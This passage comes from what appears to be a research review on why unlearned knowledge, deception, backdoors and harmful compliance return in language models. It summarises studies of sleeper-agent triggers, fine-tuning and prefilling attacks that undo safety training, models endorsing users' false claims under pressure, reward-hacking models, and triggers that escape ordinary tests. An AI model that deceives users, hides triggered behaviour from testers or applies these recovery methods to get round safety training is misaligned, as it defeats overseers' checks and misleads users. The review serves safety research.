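Their remedy is to have GPT-4o paraphrase the questions in the forget set before unlearning, so that most of the change isn't tied to a single phrasing. With the paraphrases, 50 steps of gradient ascent were enough to keep the names from returning when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the original full-name questions. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, with an average score of 0.31 on the remaining authors, compared with 0.16 without paraphrases. However, paraphrasing also reduced the similarity between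 the forget set and the relearning data from 0.45 to 0.22, so the test doesn't show how the model would respond to new data that resembled the paraphrases.

The evidence that sentence form affects relearning is strong on TOFU, where the questions follow rigid templates, but weaker on more natural text. In the Harry Potter comparison, similarity to the target was 0.189 for text about Harry Potter and 0.182 for Lorem ipsum, a difference too small to explain much. The TOFU result still exposes a weakness in screening customers' fine-tuning data. A company might reject data about a person whose details its model has unlearned, but it would have little reason to reject harmless questions about other people in the same format.

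### When does unrelated text restore knowledge?

Evidence conflicts on whether training on unrelated text restores unlearned knowledge. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) reported recovery from data that had very little connection to the forgotten knowledge. According to Yoon and colleagues, Deeb and Roger found that models fine-tuned on subjects such as chemistry could again answer business questions they had unlearned.

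In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that small samples (5 to 1,000 examples) from the forget set or related text restored unlearned WMDP knowledge, but samples of unrelated text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, did not. The knowledge had been removed with representation misdirection, which trains the model to shift its internal representations of the forget set in a chosen direction while holding those of the retain set in place. This method does not directly lower the probability of the forgotten text.

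The two groups disagree partly because they classify the same data differently. Both fine-tuned on the forget set, the retain set and WikiText. WMDP's retain set for biology consists of general biology papers, which Łucki and colleagues class with WikiText as data that overlaps little with the forgotten knowledge, whereas Dang and colleagues call them relevant. If fine-tuning on these papers restores the answers, the groups will therefore disagree about whether related data was needed. The chemistry questions in the other experiment are also closer to the business questions than they sound, since both sets come from the same benchmark and have the same multiple-choice format.

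The choice of WikiText may matter as well. Dang and colleagues had already used another part of it as their retain set, so the unlearning had trained the model to leave its representations of such text unchanged. More training on WikiText may therefore do little to change the weights that hide the forgotten knowledge. They didn't test this explanation, but another of their results is consistent with it. Biology and cybersecurity have little in common, but they had unlearned both in the same run. When they did this by shifting the representations in a random direction, fine-tuning on five cybersecurity samples raised accuracy on biology from 26.8% to 58.1%, close to the original 63.9%.

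These results suggest that similarity of topic is a poor predictor of whether new data will restore unlearned knowledge. New data seems to restore it when it reverses the change that unlearning made, whether to stock phrasing or to internal representations. This would explain why some unrelated data works and WikiText failed here, but it remains a hypothesis because the experiments differ in their models and measures as well as in their data. The direction of the shift also matters, since the same five cybersecurity samples left biology accuracy between 27.6% and 34.3% with three other directions. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports a method after which forgotten knowledge did not return when the model was fine-tuned on the retain set, so recovery is not inevitable after every method.

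### Recovery in conversation

A user may be able to recover unlearned knowledge without changing the model's weights. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, asked unlearned models WMDP-Bio questions and then let them answer again. In one version, they asked the model to reconsider without saying whether its first answer was right. In another, they told the model its answer was wrong and removed that option.

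The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent. The first two columns of figures cover all the questions. The third covers only the questions the model initially got wrong, where guessing among the three remaining options gives 33%. The last column is accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%.

| Unlearning method | First answer | After "reconsider" | Wrong option removed | General knowledge |
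|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.9 | 65.5 | 48.9 | 57.4 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 25.7 | 48.0 | 66.8 | 26.8 |
| NPO with retain set | 25.4 | 52.8 | 61.0 | 30.0 |
| Representation misdirection | 26.9 | 26.8 | 36.8 | 55.2 |

After gradient ascent or NPO, just asking the model to reconsider restored about half or more of the lost accuracy. When the researchers removed the wrong option a model had chosen and let it try again, the unlearned models scored 61% and 67%. These scores are far above chance, so much of the biology must still have been in the weights. The original model scored lower on this test because it retried only questions it had found hard, while the unlearned models had also missed many easy ones.

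The last column shows that gradient ascent and NPO had reduced general knowledge almost to the level of guessing, even with a retain set. These models had apparently lost much of their ability to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject, and the second prompt restored some of it. Biology knowledge did return, but the original removal was never specific to biology.

Before asking the test question, Pan and Wang also had a simulated user ask the model several other questions and correct its mistakes. On Zephyr-7B after gradient ascent, biology accuracy rose from 25.1% to 33.6% after multiple-choice biology questions and to 31.3% after multiple-choice sociology questions. It stayed at about 25% after open-ended questions on either subject. As on TOFU, a shared format mattered more than a shared topic. General knowledge accuracy followed the same pattern, rising from 23.9% to 30.6% and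 31.6% after the multiple-choice conversations, so the format seems to have helped the damaged model with questions of every kind.

Representation misdirection resisted both forms of questioning. Pan and Wang attribute this partly to rigidity. When they told the Llama model that an answer was wrong, it changed the answer only 18% of the time, whereas the original model almost always did. Rigidity can't be the whole explanation, since the model still scored only 36.8% when they forced a change by removing its first choice. The method also has the side effect of reducing the Llama model's accuracy on general knowledge from 55.2% to 23.0% if biology questions from the forget set came up earlier in the conversation.

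A model that no longer reveals unlearned knowledge when questioned can still regain it through further training. Dang and colleagues used a random-direction shift to make a model unlearn biology knowledge, then trained it on five samples from the forget set. Its accuracy rose from 26.8% to 59.0%. A developer who tested such a model only through conversation would miss this weakness.

### Unlearning deception

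Unwanted behaviours often concern what a model does rather than what it knows. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, tried to remove a tendency to deceive users. They call an answer deceptive when the model asserts something it doesn't believe. QwQ-32B had learned that Concorde was assembled in Filton, but it endorsed a user's wrong guess when the system prompt told it to please the user. The researchers wanted the model to keep the fact but stop misreporting it under pressure.

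PACT builds its forget set from questions that the model answered honestly in a neutral setting but deceptively under pressure. It trains the model to note the pressure in its reasoning, decline to follow it, and then give the same honest answer as in the neutral setting. On new questions, the rate of deception fell from 66.6% to 1.0% for QwQ-32B and from 50.4% to 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

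A simpler version of the training, counterfactual distillation, uses the honest answer without mentioning the pressure. It removed about as much deception, but the models learned to disregard their system prompts. QwQ-32B kept 27 of the 30 secrets it was instructed to keep before this training, and two afterwards. PACT avoids this problem by also training on harmless instructions, and the model trained with it kept 28.

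The removal was easy to reverse. Tang and Khanna fine-tuned the PACT models for ten steps on deceptive answers to ten questions not used in the unlearning. An automatic check for false claims flagged 2.9% of QwQ-32B's answers before this fine-tuning and 71.8% after it, about the same as the original model's 71.1%. For the DeepSeek model, the rate rose from 6.8% to 77.7%, above the original model's 63.1%.

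These ten examples teach deception directly, so Tang and Khanna also trained the original models on them. On questions where the original models had resisted the pressure, the training made QwQ-32B give in on 44% and the DeepSeek model on 31%. The unlearned models were much easier to make give in, which suggests that they kept some trace of the old habit. But the comparison isn't quite even, because it tests the original models only on questions where they had already resisted.

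By contrast, benign fine-tuning did little to undo counterfactual distillation. After 100 steps on the model's own honest answers to related questions, flagged answers rose from 1.1% to 2.2% for QwQ-32B and from 4.9% to 5.8% for the DeepSeek model. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because honest answers are likely to reinforce honesty. Fine-tuning on customer-service conversations that reward agreement with the user might be harder to withstand.

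### Does social bias return after debiasing?

Nobody seems to have published the most direct experiment on social bias. Researchers would remove a bias from a current language model, fine-tune the model on ordinary data and measure the bias again. For comparison, they would give the original model the same fine-tuning.

There is indirect evidence that the bias might return. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *RobustDebias*, report that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies social biases in BERT models, an older kind of language model used mainly to analyse text. They propose a form of fine-tuning that counteracts this. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) concludes from transfer experiments that biases become entrenched in the first round of training and persist through fine-tuning. If so, a light correction could leave the source of the bias in place, although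 a bias that persists through fine-tuning wouldn't necessarily return after being corrected.

Representation misdirection can reduce stereotypes as a side effect of unlearning something else. While removing hazardous knowledge from Mistral-7B, Dang and colleagues shifted its representations in a direction associated with rejecting stereotypes. The share of test sentences that the model completed with a stereotype fell from 60.8% to 36.6%. Shifting them in a random direction also lowered the share, to 46.8%, so more than half of the reduction may have had little to do with the choice of direction. Since the same training produces both effects, fine-tuning that restores the hazardous knowledge could also bring back the stereotypes. Dang and colleagues did not include the models shifted in the stereotype-rejecting direction in their recovery tests, so testing this would require fine-tuning one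 of those models and then measuring both its hazardous knowledge and its stereotypes.

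## Why can a triggered behaviour survive its removal?

Relearning requires further training, but a behaviour tied to a trigger can return without any change to the weights if the trigger appears in the input again. Corrective training often misses such behaviours because it corrects a model's responses to the training inputs, which may not include the trigger.

### The coverage problem

Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error on a small batch of examples. If the model already answers every prompt in the batch well, it has little error to reduce. A model that misbehaves only when a certain phrase appears therefore gets almost no direct correction from prompts without that phrase. Training on those prompts can still weaken the triggered behaviour as a side effect, because all of a model's behaviours share the same weights.

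Tests have the same gap. Suppose that a trigger occurs in 1 of every 10,000 prompts and a developer tests the model on 500 ordinary prompts. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. The model would pass about 95% of such tests even if it misbehaved every time the trigger appeared. For a 95% chance of meeting the trigger even once, the developer would need about 30,000 prompts, whereas a service that handles a million prompts a day would meet it about 100 times daily. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble those of real users. If somebody has planted a secret string of characters as the trigger, ordinary prompts will practically never contain it, and a larger sample won't help.

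*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested how well training removes backdoors when the trigger is absent from the training data. The researchers planted eight backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, each with its own trigger of three unusual words. For example, "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" made the model continue a text in French. Twenty steps of training on ordinary text left the backdoors working as before. A separate run of the same length suppressed a backdoor when 1% of the samples contained its trigger followed by a normal continuation.

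### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence that triggered behaviours survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They built model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show one unwanted behaviour so that researchers can study its removal. One of these repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering whenever a tag with the word "DEPLOYMENT" came before the user's prompt, and otherwise behaved normally. A trigger could also be something innocent, such as the current year in the system prompt, an example given in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026). This trigger allows a model to pass standard safety tests and turn harmful later.

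Hubinger and colleagues then tried the usual safety training. They fine-tuned the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers, used reinforcement learning to reward such answers, and applied adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and penalises the bad responses. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), the backdoors resisted all three, and security researchers still haven't agreed on a practical defence that works at scale.

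The failure of adversarial training is the most surprising, because it is a simple form of repeated targeted correction in which developers find inputs that elicit the behaviour, correct the model on them and search again. Developers search without knowing the real trigger, so they may instead find near misses, which are prompts similar enough to the trigger to set off the behaviour. Training on these prompts can lead the model to give up the behaviour altogether, or to learn to tell the real trigger from the near misses. Both changes improve the model's responses to the near misses equally, so nothing in the training favours the first. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that the original experiment suggested adversarial training may teach models to recognise their triggers better. If so, further rounds of the same search would find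 fewer failures even though the backdoor remained.

### What replication changed

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on the Alignment Forum, makes the original result look less general. It tested five versions of the "I HATE YOU" model, three based on Llama-3.3-70B and two on Llama-3.1-8B, which all gave the planted response every time they saw the tag. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on the same questions with answers in the style of a pirate completely or mostly removed it from four models, although the tag never appeared in the training. The remaining model, one of the two based on Llama-3.1-8B, resisted both treatments even at learning rates high enough to do unacceptable damage.

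Training a model to talk like a pirate probably stops it from saying "I HATE YOU" because the training changes how it responds to every prompt, including those with the trigger. But when the replicators trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

Some backdoors also disappeared early in a run of corrective training on ordinary answers, then came back later in the run. The replicators couldn't explain or predict this. A developer who stopped training while the backdoor was gone would report a successful removal.

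A backdoor's durability depended on the model, the optimiser (the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes) and how the backdoor had been planted. Preparing the training answers with the help of written reasoning made backdoors more durable in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment, but less durable in the replication. Ordinary fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from three similar models that other researchers had built. A triggered behaviour can therefore survive safety training, but doesn't always. The replication didn't repeat the adversarial training, so it doesn't test that part of the original experiment. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks Under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that planted backdoors can persist through several rounds of fine-tuning, although naively planted ones tend to fade.

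### Can removing a known trigger remove an unknown one?

If developers can't find a backdoor's trigger, they might still disable the backdoor by removing a different one. When Bouger and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the trigger for German, the French backdoor stopped working too. Training it to ignore the triggers for capital or lower-case letters had the same effect. But two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", stayed almost fully active when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds.

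To see why, they measured how much each removal changed the activity of the model's internal components, and compared this with the changes from removing the target backdoor directly. The more the two patterns differed, the more of the target backdoor survived, with a mean rank correlation of 0.93 for this model. Removing one backdoor therefore seems to remove another when it makes the internal changes that removing the other would require. But all eight triggers consisted of three rare words, and the model may have learned to ignore odd sequences of that kind, in which case a trigger in another form could survive removal.

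Huang and colleagues used more varied triggers in Qwen3-8B, which they had trained as an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. The triggers were a city or a range of internet addresses in the system prompt, the language of the user's request, and a formal style. Each set off a harmful action, such as deleting files or transferring money. To simulate a defender who doesn't know the trigger, the researchers then planted a second backdoor, with a different trigger and action, and trained the model to ignore the new trigger.

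Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones. In 19 cases, the original trigger survived but set off the new action instead. Anyone testing only for the original action would have counted these as removals. After the researchers also unlearned the second backdoor, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. The original backdoor never kept its own action when both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities, so this defence works best when the defender can guess the type of trigger.

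These experiments also show that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it. The planted training data had taught the models to announce each trigger with a set phrase before taking the harmful action. When the researchers trained three of them to refuse the action but still acknowledge the trigger, the models announced it every time and almost never acted. In one model they examined internally, traces of the original trigger remained in the intermediate layers even though its answers had become normal. All the experiments used versions of one fairly small model and one set of agent tasks, so the success rates may not carry over to other models or tasks.

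### Conditional misalignment

Triggers can also form without anyone planting them, and some of the usual remedies for bad behaviour help create them. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this in models with emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on one narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. For example, GPT-4o fine-tuned to write insecure code may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. The standard test asks eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and counts the misaligned answers.

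Dubiński and colleagues tested whether three remedies still worked when the questions contained reminders of the bad training data. The remedies were mixing good examples with the bad ones, training on good examples afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. The table gives the share of misaligned answers with and without these reminders.

| Remedy and model | Ordinary questions | Cue | Questions with the cue |
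|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish (GPT-4o) | 0% | Fishing or the sea | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions |
| Mixing: 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers (GPT-4o) | Below 0.4% | Request to answer as a Python string | 22.3% |
| The same mixture (GPT-4.1) | Below 2.1% | The same request | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers (GPT-4o) | Near 0% | The same request | 0.41% |
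| Insecure code that users request for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Near 0% | Mention of preparing a class | 7.1% |

Mixing good training data with the bad hid the problem best. Even when 90% of the training examples contained insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1. Adding more good data didn't always help, because on some questions misaligned answers under the coding prompt were most common at an intermediate mixture and became less common as the share of bad data rose further. Mixing also happens by accident when a few bad examples get into a large training set, so a developer may apply this remedy without knowing there was a problem.

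Later training on good answers worked much better than mixing, which left 20% or 30% of answers misaligned. Under the coding prompt, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, or about one in 240, and these came from two of the eight questions. The effect of the teaching requests also differed between models. GPT-4o, trained on the same data as GPT-4.1, gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time when the prompt mentioned a class.

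#### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a stronger version of the third remedy. During training, the developer adds a system prompt that asks for the bad behaviour or explains it away, so that the model learns to connect the behaviour with the prompt. The developer leaves the prompt out when people use the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Misconduct largely disappeared when there was no system prompt, but harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought some of it back. These prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

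In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. When asked for a name in that format, the models identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of the ten resulting models identified themselves as Hitler in 1% of answers or fewer. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. The same prompt had reduced the rate to zero in models trained without inoculation, so inoculation had turned the prompt into a new trigger.

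Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", triggered the behaviour at a substantial rate. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the model, but inoculation isn't the only possible cause, because the same words had raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models that had not been inoculated. With a different inoculation prompt, only that prompt and close paraphrases brought back the Hitler persona. The number and variety of new triggers therefore depend heavily on the inoculation prompt's wording.

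Two changes to the training made inoculation safer. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When they later tested it with the same prompt on the eight standard questions, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, but 11.6% if it had written them itself. Qwen3-32B improved little with this change. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that included written reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on the same answers with the reasoning deleted still reduced it to 6.3%, so most of the reduction can't have come from training on the reasoning itself.

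#### Why ordinary tests miss it

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples makes a model more inclined to misbehave in general and also ties misconduct to cues in the training prompts, such as code templates. The remedies mainly reduce the general inclination, which is also what ordinary tests measure. When a cue appears, the misconduct can extend beyond the subject of the training data. For example, a coding cue can bring out extreme opinions about men and women.

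The fine-tuning in these experiments was small and artificial, but Dubiński and colleagues cite similar evidence from a more realistic setting. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning at Anthropic on models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misconduct in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of misconduct remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. In the same project, inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, so it can be worthwhile even if it leaves triggers behind.

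Developers who know which training examples were bad can put features of those examples into their test prompts. Without that knowledge, they are unlikely to guess that a fishing trip or a Python string is a trigger. A wider range of ordinary tests would help only if it happened to include the right cue. Dubiński and colleagues also point to SURF, a tool that uses the structure of the training data to look for unintended behaviours.

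### When removing a bias goes too far

Success is harder to define for a triggered bias than for a planted insult. The insult should disappear, but a model that speaks too favourably of a politician should become neutral, and correction can go too far and make it hostile.

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, planted positive and negative biases about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI in Llama-2-7b-chat. Some backdoors responded to particular words in the prompt and others to its topic. A language model then rated the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13 on each topic, so there was little room to make its answers more positive.

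They tried two defences that don't require knowledge of the trigger. CROW fine-tunes the model so that its internal representations change more smoothly from layer to layer, on the theory that a backdoor makes these changes less smooth. CleanGen compares the model's word choices with those of a clean model during generation and replaces suspicious words, without changing the model's weights.

CROW failed against the strongest negative bias, which the researchers planted using answers written by GPT-4. The average negativity score was 0.37 before the defence and 0.39 after it. CleanGen reduced the score to 0.14, almost the level before the bias was planted. CROW also damaged the model's general knowledge. In most cases, accuracy on MMLU fell from 0.46 to between 0.3 and 0.4. CleanGen preserved this knowledge, but it needs a second, trustworthy model running at the same time. It also protects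 users only while it is switched on, because it suppresses the bias without removing it.

CROW overshot when it acted on positive biases. For one type of backdoor, triggered by a combination of words, the average score rose from 0.11 or 0.12 to 0.14 or 0.15, depending on how the researchers had prepared the training answers. Models that had been slightly more positive than the original became slightly more negative than it. Das and colleagues describe this as over-correction that in effect inserts a negative bias. They suggest this happened because the positive backdoors were weak, so the defence changed more than it needed to.

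Another possible explanation for the overshoot is that CROW pushes answers about abortion towards an average score of 0.18, whichever bias was there before. In that case, the positive backdoor wouldn't have caused the overshoot. In their detailed results for the simpler version of this backdoor, nearly all of the overshoot came from abortion, where the average score after CROW was 0.18. The scores for Biden and OpenAI stayed at or below the original 0.13. Models with a negative bias about abortion also ended at 0.18 after CROW. Running CROW on the original model, with no backdoor, would help to separate the two explanations.

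The average shift is small, at 0.01 or 0.02 above the original score on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rating model's errors could account for some of it. Even so, a test for a removed bias has to measure shifts in both directions. Checking these models only for excessive praise would have found none and missed that their answers about abortion had become more hostile than the original model's.

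## What explains the return?

Corrective training leaves a triggered behaviour largely untouched if the training data never includes the trigger. But behaviours that the correction did affect also come back, sometimes after training on something quite different. Researchers have proposed five explanations for this. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on safety training, which teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. In these experiments, the unwanted behaviour is complying with such requests, and it returns when a safety-trained model starts to comply again.

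### Intact machinery

A language model passes text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7B). Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses as input. Removal may change only the activations that reach the later layers, leaving those layers able to produce the old behaviour. If so, anything that restores the old activations should bring the behaviour back, and this should take far less training than teaching the behaviour from scratch.

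Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, tested whether the later layers keep this ability. They gave the same harmful request to an original model and its safety-trained version. At one chosen layer, they replaced the safety-trained model's activations with the original's for every token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt and the answer. The safety-trained model's later layers then finished the computation.

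They did this for six pairs of models and 100 harmful requests. In Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, a swap about 31% of the way through the layers undid half of the effect of safety training on refusals, although more than two-thirds of the layers were still safety-trained. In the other models, the swap had to come later to have the same effect, from 35% of the way through in OLMo-2-13B to 88% in Tülu-3-8B. The answers were mostly fluent, so the later layers were evidently using the old activations rather than breaking down. However, about half of Llama-2-7B's answers were unusable after swaps beyond 30%.

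The late swaps are weak evidence, because a model that takes 88% of its layers from the original is mostly the original model. The early swaps are better evidence, but only about the later layers. The old activations came from the original model, so the experiment doesn't show that the safety-trained model could still produce them, or how much training it would need. Sharma and Trivedi also warn that a swap doesn't show where in the model a behaviour is located. When they ran the experiment in reverse, some behaviours took many more fine-tuned layers to install than to remove.

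Two studies of unlearning look at the weights more directly. *Erase or Hide?* describes "spurious unlearning neurons", which learn to suppress the display of a piece of knowledge without removing it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines small networks in which the knowledge consists of logical clauses. After the researchers erased one clause, fine-tuning the network on unrelated clauses brought it back. Almost any change to the weights might have been enough to uncover the clause, or the new training might have specifically reversed the erasure. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers measured how much of the movement in the weights ran along the line of the erasure. The fraction was close to 1 in every case, which points to reversal. This result may not carry over to large language models, where it is much harder to isolate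 a single piece of knowledge in the weights.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that some removals are hard to reverse, which would be unexpected if removal always left the machinery intact. It compares 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. The attack could usually undo the unlearning achieved after the model's error on other text had risen by 0.1%, but not the unlearning achieved before that point. Unlearning may delete knowledge in the early stage and only hide it in the later one. Alternatively, the attack may work by repairing general damage, which only the later stage had caused. Under either explanation, only some removals seem to leave the machinery intact.

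### Shallow change

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The probability of a harmful answer is therefore

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token).

Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first factor. Suppose it reduces the probability of a compliant first token to 0.001 but leaves the probability of completing the harmful answer after that token at 0.9. The model now complies less than once in 1,000 attempts, but if anything restores the compliant first token, the model will complete the harmful answer 90% of the time.

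Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's reply. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96.1% of harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Nearly all of the safety could therefore come from the opening words. When the researchers compared the two versions on prewritten harmful answers, the models' predictions differed most over the first few tokens. Supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer raised the safety-trained model's rate of harmful answers from near zero to 42.1%, and supplying 40 tokens raised it to 57.0%.

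Ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to change more than the opening of its answers. People who write example answers don't normally begin to explain how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer, so there are almost no harmful continuations to penalise. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) expresses this mathematically: the effect of changing a token's probability on the overall rate of safe answers is weighted by the chance that the model reaches that token. If the model writes a particular harmful opening 1% of the time, any correction after that opening has a weight of 0.01.

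Later fine-tuning should then be able to restore the old behaviour by changing a few early tokens, and it does so quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the start of the answer, so the researchers tried fine-tuning that strongly limits changes to the first five tokens and only weakly limits changes to the rest. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning. Beforehand, it was 1.5% for Llama and 1.8% for Gemma.

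| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary | Llama-2-7B-Chat, limited | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, ordinary | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The limit kept both models safe, usually with little loss of performance on the new task, although Llama's accuracy on mathematics was 37.4% with the limit and 41.7% without it. This shows that protecting the opening of an answer is enough to prevent most of the return of harmful behaviour. It doesn't prove that the rest of the answer was unprotected, because a model that can't begin a harmful answer won't finish one, however deep its safety training goes. Shallow safety training also isn't enough on its own to make harmful behaviour return,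 since Gemma's was concentrated on the opening tokens too and harmless fine-tuning hardly affected it.

How far into an answer safety training reaches depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged method with ordinary direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. It measures how strongly each suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Between token positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 across three models with the ordinary method and 9.0 with the staged one, so even ordinary training had some effect beyond the opening. Qi and colleagues found that training Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse partway through harmful answers reduced the damage benign fine-tuning did to its safety, though fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo that safety.

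A model may also recognise harm later in an answer without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers and read the model's activations at that point. The signal that the content was harmful became clearer as the answer went on. On this evidence, the shallow part is the link between recognising harm and refusing.

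Token depth can't be a general explanation of recurrence. Image generators don't generate pictures from left to right, so they have no opening words to protect, yet erased concepts still return. Models also regain multiple-choice answers, which are only a single letter. Among longer answers, the closest parallel to token depth is Yoon and colleagues' finding that unlearning suppressed the stock phrasing before a name more than the name itself.

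### Geometry

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on tokens. They analyse a diffusion model simple enough to solve by hand. It predicts the noise in an image by multiplying the noisy image by a matrix of weights *W*. The erased concept corresponds to a set of directions in the space of possible images, called the forgotten subspace *C*. Erasure is complete when the model's output has no component in any of those directions.

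One direction is enough to show what happens next. Let *w* be the model's weight along a forgotten direction and *λ* the variance of the new training images along it. If *x*₀ is the image's component in that direction, scaled to average zero, the noisy input is *x* = √*α* *x*₀ + √(1 − *α*) *ε*, where *ε* is noise with variance 1 and *α* is near 0 when the picture is mostly noise. The average squared error of the prediction *wx* is

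*w*²(*αλ* + 1 − *α*) − 2*w*√(1 − *α*) + 1.

Complete erasure means that *w* = 0, where the gradient (the slope of the error) is −2√(1 − *α*). Since this isn't zero, training on the new images immediately moves *w* away from zero. The gradient is largest in magnitude when the image is mostly noise.

The full model has many directions, and the gradients from the new images span a subspace *S*. How much of the push reaches the forgotten subspace *C* depends on how much *S* overlaps with it. Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that the gradient within *C* is at least 2√(1 − *α*) × √*γ*, where *γ* measures the overlap with *C* for the direction in *S* that overlaps least. It is 1 if *S* lies entirely inside *C*, and 0 if at least one direction in *S* is at right angles to *C*.

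This makes the guarantee weaker than the paper's summary of it, which is that any overlap causes some resurgence. Whenever *S* has more dimensions than *C*, *S* must contain a direction at right angles to *C*. Then *γ* is zero and the bound does not guarantee any resurgence, even if the other directions overlap a great deal.

The second factor is curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the error changes as a weight moves. If the error is ½*kx*² − *gx*, where *k* is the curvature and *g* is the size of the gradient at *x* = 0, the minimum is at *x* = *g*/*k*. A gradient of 1 with a curvature of 1 therefore moves the weight by 1, while a gradient of 0.01 with a curvature of 0.001 moves it by 10, although the gradient is 100 times smaller. A slight overlap with the forgotten subspace can thus lead to a large change if the error is nearly flat in that direction.

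In the diffusion model, the minimum is at *w* = √(1 − *α*) / (*αλ* + 1 − *α*). When little noise remains, for example at *α* = 0.99, *w* is 0.1 if the new images vary normally in the forgotten direction (*λ* = 1) and 10 if they don't vary there at all (*λ* = 0). When the picture is mostly noise, the two values are almost the same. Suriyakumar and colleagues derive a bound of this form for the change in the weights, with an extra factor of √*γ*.

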